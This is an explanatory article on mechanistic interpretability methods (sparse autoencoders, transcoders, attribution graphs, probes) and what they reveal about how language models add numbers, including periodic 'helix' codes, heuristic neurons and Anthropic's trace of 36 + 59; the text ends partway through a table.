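# Using feature extraction to study how language models solve multi-step mathematical problems

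## Features, how they are extracted, and how claims about them are tested

Large language models add numbers, solve word problems and write proofs using procedures that nobody programmed. These procedures are encoded in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the procedures from a model's internal activity. In feature extraction, one of its main techniques, researchers break this activity into parts that a person can describe, such as "this number ends in 6", and trace how the parts combine into an answer.

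Mathematics suits this work because a researcher knows in advance which intermediate results to look for, whereas a task like detecting sarcasm has no agreed intermediate results. The expression (4 + 5) × 3 has the intermediate result 9, so a model that solves it in steps should represent 9 before it produces 27.

In some experiments, the model must answer immediately, as with a two-digit sum. In others, it can first write out its solution steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Each new token is generated with the model's earlier text as input, so the model doesn't have to keep a result internally once it has written it down. The usual source of longer problems is GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems that take several arithmetic steps. It was a hard test when OpenAI introduced it in 2021. Children between nine and twelve scored 60% and OpenAI's system scored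 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, and by 2023 the company's top model had little trouble with it.

The models whose internals researchers have studied in most detail, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and researchers mostly test them on problems at or below this level. The strongest systems are far beyond it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 after working with an internal version of Claude, and that two bodies behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that a human-readable account is still missing.

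### Inside a transformer

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation at the token's position. A stack of layers then works on the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, each layer adds two things to it:

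$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (its attention pattern) and copies over a linear transformation of their activations, weighted accordingly. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

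In the prompt "36+59=", the two operands are at different positions, so attention has to bring information about both to the "=" position before an MLP there can combine them. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so information added by an early layer normally remains available to later layers.

Neurons are the obvious units to study, but most of them are polysemantic: a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write the standard model as

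$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i, \qquad h \in \mathbb{R}^m,\; m < d$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up its neighbours. This is interference. It does little damage as long as features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely collide.

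How well features can be recovered also depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse features stored in a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. They report that every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, whereas a readout that sets negative numbers to zero recovers both almost completely as the features become rarer. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large trained models, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it on their own, because perpendicular feature directions that are not aligned with the neurons also make neurons polysemantic.

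### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes an activation $x$, encodes it as a long list $f$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

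$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is its strength on this input. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The loss has one term for reconstruction error and one that penalises the total size of the code, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent.

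A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take two dimensions and three features: "ends in 6" with direction (1, 0), "between 30 and 40" with direction (0, 1), and "is a calendar year" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder measure the activation along each direction, subtract 0.2 and apply the ReLU. Suppose the activation at the token "36" is (3, 1). The three measurements are 3, 1 and −2.6, so the code is

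$$f = (2.8,\; 0.8,\; 0)$$

and the reconstruction is 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 0.8). An error of (0.2, 0.2) remains, with squared length 0.08. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sparsity term adds 0.36 and the loss is 0.44. The ReLU has also removed the interference, since a purely linear readout would have reported −2.6 for a calendar year that is not there.

If all three features occur at once, with strengths 3, 1 and 2, their sum is (1.8, −0.6) and the encoder returns (1.6, 0, 0). It recovers the first feature at about half its strength and misses the other two, which is why the method depends on sparsity, meaning that few features occur at once.

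The leftover 0.2 comes from the penalty, which pushes values toward zero. Many recent SAEs avoid this shrinkage with JumpReLU, a function that passes a number through unchanged above a learned threshold and returns zero below it. Their loss counts the active features instead of summing their sizes. Other SAEs keep only the $K$ largest entries. Real SAEs still leave an error, partly because no dictionary has a direction for everything in the activation.

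Even when an SAE's reconstruction error is low, what it misses can also matter to the model's output. He and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and allowed an average of 80 or 160 features to be active per token. Going from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance that the SAEs explained, but it did change how well the model predicted text when the researchers ran it on the reconstructions.

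Researchers then label the features, usually by looking at the texts on which each is most active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, reports numerous mistakes in labelling arithmetic features from text alone, which the researchers noticed only when they plotted the features over every pair of operands from 0 to 99. Features can also be too narrow. The same group wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. Researchers work around this by grouping similar features by hand, which makes the analysis somewhat less objective. Interpretability scores don't reliably show whether an SAE has learned good features either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained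 ones on several standard evaluations.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the mixed results of SAEs by differences between tasks. SAEs do poorly at detecting concepts chosen in advance. On 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, classifiers trained on SAE features failed to beat those trained on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that the researcher could not have named beforehand, which is what anyone asking how a model adds needs to do.

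### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features an activation contains, but not how the model computed them. To study the computation, researchers can use a transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input and so learns a sparse substitute for the MLP. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. A researcher can take the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector to measure how strongly the first feeds into the second.

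A cross-layer transcoder extends this by letting a feature write to its own layer's MLP output and to all later ones. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, with $x^\ell$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the estimate of that layer's MLP output,

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

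Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}^\ell$ summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Cross-layer features shorten explanations because models often repeat and strengthen the same signal over many layers, and a single cross-layer feature replaces the whole chain. On a prompt about capitals, using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. However, the collapsed version no longer has the same causal structure as the model. In that example, the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

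Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. The substituted model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts by using only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, 50% agreement is too low for the substitute to stand in for the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, meaning how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, from replacement, meaning how closely the whole substituted model behaves like the original.

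Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate replacement model for each prompt, with transcoders in place of the MLPs. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold both fixed in the replacement. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. The replacement model then reproduces the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear.

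An attribution graph is a drawing of this arithmetic. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the added differences, which appear as error nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether directly along the residual stream or through the fixed attention heads. Suppose an "ends in 6" feature has activation 2.8 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to some later feature. That edge contributes 1.4 to the later feature's input. If another feature contributes 0.9 and an error node 0.3, the later feature receives 2.6, and it becomes active if 2.6 exceeds its threshold. Just over a tenth of its input would then come from the error node, which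 nobody can interpret because error nodes have no incoming edges to trace.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $N$, they compute the influence of each node over paths of every length as

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

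Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then pruning the edges in a similar way. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. A less strict setting kept 236 and raised the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. This score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes. A published diagram usually shows a hand-picked part of the pruned graph with similar features merged, as the well-known graph for 36 + 59 does.

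The method's worst gap is probably its treatment of attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph records what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature for text following "(b)" but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs for word problems could have the same gap, since attention plausibly selects which of several numbers to use. A year later, *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for cross-layer transcoders, still lists frozen attention as a limitation, along with the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues put that compute at roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 processor for a 9-billion-parameter model with 5 million features,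 which partly explains why the models in this literature are small.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter if another feature suppressed them. And a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation. To gauge this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the adjusted model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. On this evidence, I would be more careful with long chains in a graph than with short ones.

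### Reading a value and changing it

Researchers have simpler tools as well. A probe is a small classifier or regression that they train to read a chosen quantity from activations, most often a linear one:

$$\hat{q} = w \cdot x + b$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information present in model activations. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what follows from finding information there. Suppose an activation $x = a\,u + b\,v$ holds the operands $a$ and $b$ along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, both of length 1. The probe $w = u + v$ returns $a + b$ exactly, although the model has not added anything yet. The probe will also work on new operands, so testing it on them can't show whether the model has computed the sum.

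The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and converts it to logits the same way the model does after its final layer. If the top token for "(4 + 5) × 3 =" is "9" halfway through the model and "27" at the end, that suggests the model computes 9 as an intermediate result. Not finding "9" is much weaker evidence that the model skips this step, because a middle layer may store 9 along directions that the final conversion does not pick up.

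Researchers test whether a model uses a value by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes a feature or sets an activation to zero or to an average. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run, and it works best with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one token. For example, researchers can run "36+59=" and "36+58=", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer moves from 95 towards 94. Because the prompts differ only in the last digit, any difference the patch introduces comes from that digit. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature, often well outside its normal range.

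Both ablation and steering can give misleading results. Ablating a feature may leave the answer intact because a parallel route supplies the same information. Steering strongly enough in almost any direction will damage the output, so a steering result needs to be compared with the effect of steering by the same amount in random directions. Researchers often choose the strength by trial and error. In the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues found that reversing the sign of the feature for an upcoming letter A had only a minor effect, but an intervention five times as strong had a clear one. They also point out that with attention fixed, steering a feature is nearly certain to change the features it feeds directly, because the edge and the experiment rely on the same linear arithmetic. Effects further downstream are more informative, such as whether suppressing one feature lowers a second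 and, through it, a third and the probability of the predicted answer.

### Three different claims

Much confusion in this literature comes from conflating three claims: that a quantity can be read from the model, that the model uses it, and that it distinguishes correct steps from wrong ones.

Probes and the logit lens test whether a quantity can be read from a model's activations. Showing that the model uses the quantity requires interventions that have the predicted effect on the answer. Shi and colleagues grade claims on a similar six-level scale, from a feature's presence in an activation up to an explanation of the network's computation, and place a successful probe near the bottom.

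Whether a feature distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones is a separate question from whether the model uses it, and testing this requires steps that someone has labeled as correct or incorrect. A feature for "ends in 6" may help the model compute 36 + 59 but be just as active when it answers 85 as when it answers 95, so it can't help catch the mistake. A feature can also predict errors without causing them. Models make more errors on larger numbers, so a feature that merely responds to large numbers will predict errors to some extent. A fair test therefore matches problems for difficulty and checks whether the feature adds anything to simpler signals, such as the model's confidence in its answer. The evidence is stronger if changing the feature on incorrect steps leads the model to get them right more often than a random change of the same size does.

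## Adding two numbers in open models: periodic codes and heuristic neurons

One of the simplest mathematical tasks for a language model is adding two small numbers and giving the sum as its next token. In 2024 and early 2025, before Anthropic published its attribution graphs, researchers proposed two explanations of how models do this. In one, the model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by adding angles. In the other, hundreds of neurons each apply a crude rule, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and the model outputs the number with the most support from the active rules.

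For both accounts, the researchers worked directly on the activations and neurons of open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. They did not rely on sparse autoencoders or transcoders, and they kept the numbers small enough for each to be a single token.

### Periodic codes in GPT-2-XL

A property is periodic with period $T$ if it repeats every $T$ numbers. For example, being even has period 2, and the last digit has period 10. Fourier analysis splits a list of values, such as the scores a layer gives to the numbers from 0 to 520, into waves of different periods. Waves with long periods have low frequencies.

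Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out problems. They applied the logit lens to the output of every attention and MLP layer. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and attention in layer 40 added waves with periods of 5 and 10 to the scores. Most MLP layers also favoured numbers close to the answer, 108. The sum of five waves from the model's final scores was enough to pick out 108.

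The model would need both long and short waves to distinguish 108 from all other numbers. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 has the value 1 there and −0.68 at 300, so it separates 108 from distant numbers. But its value at 107 is 0.9999, almost the same as at 108. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 107 completely, with values of 1 and −1, but its value at 300 is also 1.

To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either those with periods longer than about 10 or those of about 10 and shorter. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to the following values:

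| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, without long waves in the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit, and without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly does modular addition, finding the remainder of the sum on division by 2, 5 or 10. This split is clearer for size than for modular addition. Accuracy is 78% when only attention loses its short waves but 27% when the MLPs lose theirs too, so the MLPs must also do a good part of the modular addition.

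The periodic code comes from ordinary pre-training on text. GPT-2-XL did not develop it when trained on addition from random starting weights. That model scored 94.4%, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when it started with a pre-trained model's number embeddings, the activations for number tokens before the first layer.

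The evidence for models without fine-tuning was weaker. GPT-J and Phi-2, given four worked examples in the prompt, had similar waves in their layer outputs, and most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not inspect. These patterns are consistent with a periodic code, but they don't show that the models use one.

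The same four researchers qualified part of the argument in an April 2026 preprint, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They report that number embeddings show strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in nearly every kind of model, including simple word embeddings from before the transformer. The same waves appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The researchers also trained several 300-million-parameter networks on identical text and probed the embeddings for the remainder of each number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for remainders on division by 10. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger wave with period 10 but scored at chance.

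A wave in the spectrum guarantees only that the average embedding of numbers ending in 6 differs from the average for some other ending. If embeddings vary enough within each group, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues include their own 2024 paper among those that inferred too much from such spectra. This objection applies less to the filtering experiments, because they changed the model's answers.

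### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned the periodic code into a formula and proposed a way to add with it. They studied three models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, the researchers found waves with short periods and also a component that rises almost steadily with the number. Their formula for the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ includes both:

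$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$, which the researchers fit by regression, assigns a direction in the residual stream to each of the nine entries of $B(a)$. With only one period, the cosine and sine would move around a circle as $a$ grows while the first entry moves along a line, so the numbers would lie on a helix. Four periods give four circles that share one line, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

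A good fit shows only that the helix can be read from the model, so they also tested whether the model uses it. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix value for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation for the right number. The nine directions along which the activations vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, whereas one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

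Adding on the helix means adding angles, and the researchers call the procedure the "Clock" algorithm. They took the idea and the name from 2023 studies of tiny transformers trained on modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a model computing 55 + 71 on a circle of 113 steps: the total of 126 steps passes a full turn and ends at 13. For 36 + 59, the four circles of the helix give:

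| Period | Angle per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 is at 36 × 36° = 1296°, which is three full turns plus 216°. The circle with period 100 is enough to give 95, but a small error would change the answer because 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart, whereas they are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 have the same angles and something else has to distinguish them. The linear component could do this, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons whose effect on the answer has a period of 200.

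Adding angles takes more than adding activations. On the circle with period 10, the number 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59). The sum of these two points is (0, −1.18), which points to 270° and would mean a last digit of 7.5. The correct angle of 180° requires products, as in the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1, the cosine of 180°. MLPs can approximate products because they are nonlinear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses such an identity but could not isolate the calculation, so the central step of the algorithm remains a hypothesis.

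In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both operands to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer. This seems to contradict the finding that attention computes the modular part of the sum in GPT-2-XL. The models differ, and fine-tuning may also contribute to the discrepancy. But a few late attention heads in GPT-J also write the helix for the sum to the output after receiving it from earlier MLPs. If we measured only what each layer writes towards the answer, those heads would appear to have done a calculation that the MLPs did.

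Storing numbers on circles probably makes addition more robust to noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fits GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997). But adding two numbers by their positions on this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

The helix account fits Llama 3.1 8B least well, although Llama is the best of the three models at addition. A helix works well for its operands, but a helix for the sum at the last token recovers much less of the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified procedure, perhaps because its MLPs have a gate that multiplies two values computed from the activation. The helix also did worse than the nine strongest directions when GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, divided by 5 or solved x − a = 0. Models such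 as Gemma-2-9B, which split every number into digits, need further steps to combine the digits.

### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from single neurons instead of number representations. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four arithmetic operations, mostly with operands up to 300. Patching showed that addition in Llama 3 8B needs only six attention heads, several of which copy the operands and the operator to the last token. From layer 16 onwards, a probe could read the answer at that token. The researchers then patched the MLP neurons in these later layers one at a time and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5%, accounted for nearly all of the model's performance.

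Many plots of individual neurons' activations over every pair of operands showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it therefore raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal operands. Some respond to only one operand and pass information to later layers without raising the scores of particular answers.

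To classify the neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues listed the prompts to which each rule applies. For a rule that applied to 1,000 prompts, for example, they took the 1,000 prompts on which a neuron was most active, or on which it most favoured the correct answer, and assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of them were on the rule's list. They assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. This figure needs some caution because the threshold allows up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts to fall outside its rule, and because the researchers had derived the rules by looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that the categories reflect human ideas of what a rule is.

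None of these rules determines the answer to a sum on its own, but several together can. Suppose that for 36 + 59 three neurons are active: one for results from 90 to 99, one for odd results and one for multiples of 5. Each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule, so 95 scores 3 and no other number scores more than 2. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It differs from memorisation because no neuron stores the whole sum, and from column addition because the neurons don't depend on a fixed sequence of steps.

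Two ablation experiments support the claim that the model uses the rules. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule and compared prompts where the rule applied with prompts where it didn't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points where the rule applied, more than on the other prompts. The account predicts a partial drop because the remaining rules still favour the right answer. In the second, they switched off neurons whose rules matched each prompt's operands and result. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. At every stage of Pythia's training they examined, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

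The rules explain the model's errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a lack of rules did not cause the errors. Those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly lower total score than in the solved problems, but the difference was too small to be useful for detecting errors.

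### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, preprint, July 2026) examines whether three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, also use the same neurons for one-step word problems and Python code. Format clearly affects performance, as the 8-billion-parameter model solved 75% of the multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

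The researchers ranked the important neurons separately for each format and selected those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the rankings, which suggests that the formats share a small set of important neurons. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved almost all of the correct answer's score once the lists reached 100 to 500 neurons per layer. The test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so it doesn't show how the model finds the operands in a sentence.

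Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the neurons write answers in a form that works across formats, but it doesn't locate the original fault. The copied neurons promote the answer that the successful run had already computed, so copying them would also repair a failure that began when the model misread an operand.

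It is also less certain that the neurons keep the same function across formats than that the model reuses them. When the researchers classified the shared neurons by Nikankin and colleagues' method, only 31% on average, and 54% for addition, received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

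The findings of the two accounts overlap a great deal, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats them as opposed, one algorithmic and one heuristic. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that a few attention heads bring the operands to the last token, where about 1% of the MLP neurons produce the answer. Many of the rules also look like parts of the helix. A neuron for odd results has period 2, a neuron for results ending in 5 has period 10, and a neuron for a range of results matches a section of a long wave or of the line. The invented rules for 95 above combine an estimate of size with remainders, as GPT-2-XL does according to Zhou and colleagues.

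Nikankin and colleagues make a narrower objection than their title suggests. They accept the periodic features but say these give only a partial view, because Zhou and colleagues mainly studied a model fine-tuned on addition and many neurons follow other kinds of rule. The rules they catalogue include remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, and the helix has no circles with those periods. They also found that some neurons stay inactive on prompts where their rule applies. Such gaps would be odd in an exact algorithm, but a noisy version of the Clock could also have them, so they don't show which account is right.

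The most direct link comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a May 2026 preprint by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues. They trained probes on ordinary sums in Llama 3.1 8B to read the answer's angle for several periods, then used the probe directions to change these angles while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?", changing the underlying sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June, and across the tasks the answers shifted towards the intended targets. The new values had to be ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer. The researchers also traced the sum to 28 neurons that fall into groups by period. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow pointing at the angle of the sum.

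Independent rules would not need to fit together in this way. For addition in this model, the evidence favours the view that the heuristic neurons are parts of a periodic code and that the two accounts describe the same computation at different levels. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly uses "bag of heuristics" as a high-level description that does not identify a unique mechanism. The case for merging the accounts is much weaker for multiplication and division, because the helix captures less of what the model uses for them and the most important neurons differ considerably from those for addition.

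## Tracing 36 + 59 through the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The studies of GPT-J and the Llama models started from number representations or single neurons. In March 2025, Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released five months earlier, and used an attribution graph to trace a single sum, 36 + 59, from the operands to the answer. In two companion papers, Ameisen and colleagues build and test the graph, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examine one of its features in other kinds of text. Anthropic published both papers itself. Several outside researchers reviewed a draft of the first, including Yaniv Nikankin, lead author on the study of heuristic neurons.

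The full prompt is "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the prefix "calc:", but Anthropic's 18-layer research model adds much better with it, and the researchers wanted to compare the two. On prompts of this form, Haiku is always right and the research model is right 98.6% of the time. Both models have similar kinds of addition features, but the research model's are less precise, which may explain its errors.

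The features come from a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million of them, with about 235 active on an average token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so error nodes can account for a considerable part of the model's computation on a prompt.

The addition example is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. They say the examples prove that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but can't guarantee it. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding such a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words.

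### Reading a feature from its operand plot

To find out what each feature computes, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activation at the "=" token. They drew the results as an operand plot, a square grid with the first operand on one axis and the second on the other. The colour of each point shows how active the feature was for that sum.

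The pattern a feature makes on the plot shows what it responds to. A feature that depends on only one operand produces stripes parallel to an axis. One that depends on the sum produces diagonals, because pairs with the same sum, such as 30 + 62 and 31 + 61, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a thick diagonal band, and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" produces thin diagonals ten steps apart. A feature that requires one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 produces isolated points in a regular pattern.

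Without these plots, the researchers mistook a feature of the last kind for "the sum ends in 5". The mistake is easy to make from text examples because adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives a result ending in 5. But only 200 of the 10,000 sums combine those two digits, while 1,000 end in 5. On 37 + 58, for example, a feature for the result would be active and a feature for 6 and 9 would not. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing features for rough size at different scales, and some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers because those numbers were common in the texts.

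For two-digit addition, an operand plot completely describes when a feature is active. Most of the other behaviours the two papers study, such as refusing a harmful request, have no comparable grid, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect their feature labels are much less accurate for those behaviours.

### From the operands to 95

The graph begins at the two number tokens, where features represent each number's last digit, exact value and approximate size. Attention moves this information to the "=" token, where the rest of the calculation happens.

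The first features at "=" are "add" features, which respond to one operand whatever the other is, such as "add a number ending in 9". Next come lookup-table features, which respond to a combination of operand properties. They resemble entries in the addition table that children memorise, where 6 and 9 lead to a 5 in the ones place. The lookup-table features then activate sum features, which represent a property of the result. The main features on two of the paths are:

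| Stage | Ones-digit path | Low-precision path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | add a number ending in 9 | add a number near 57 |
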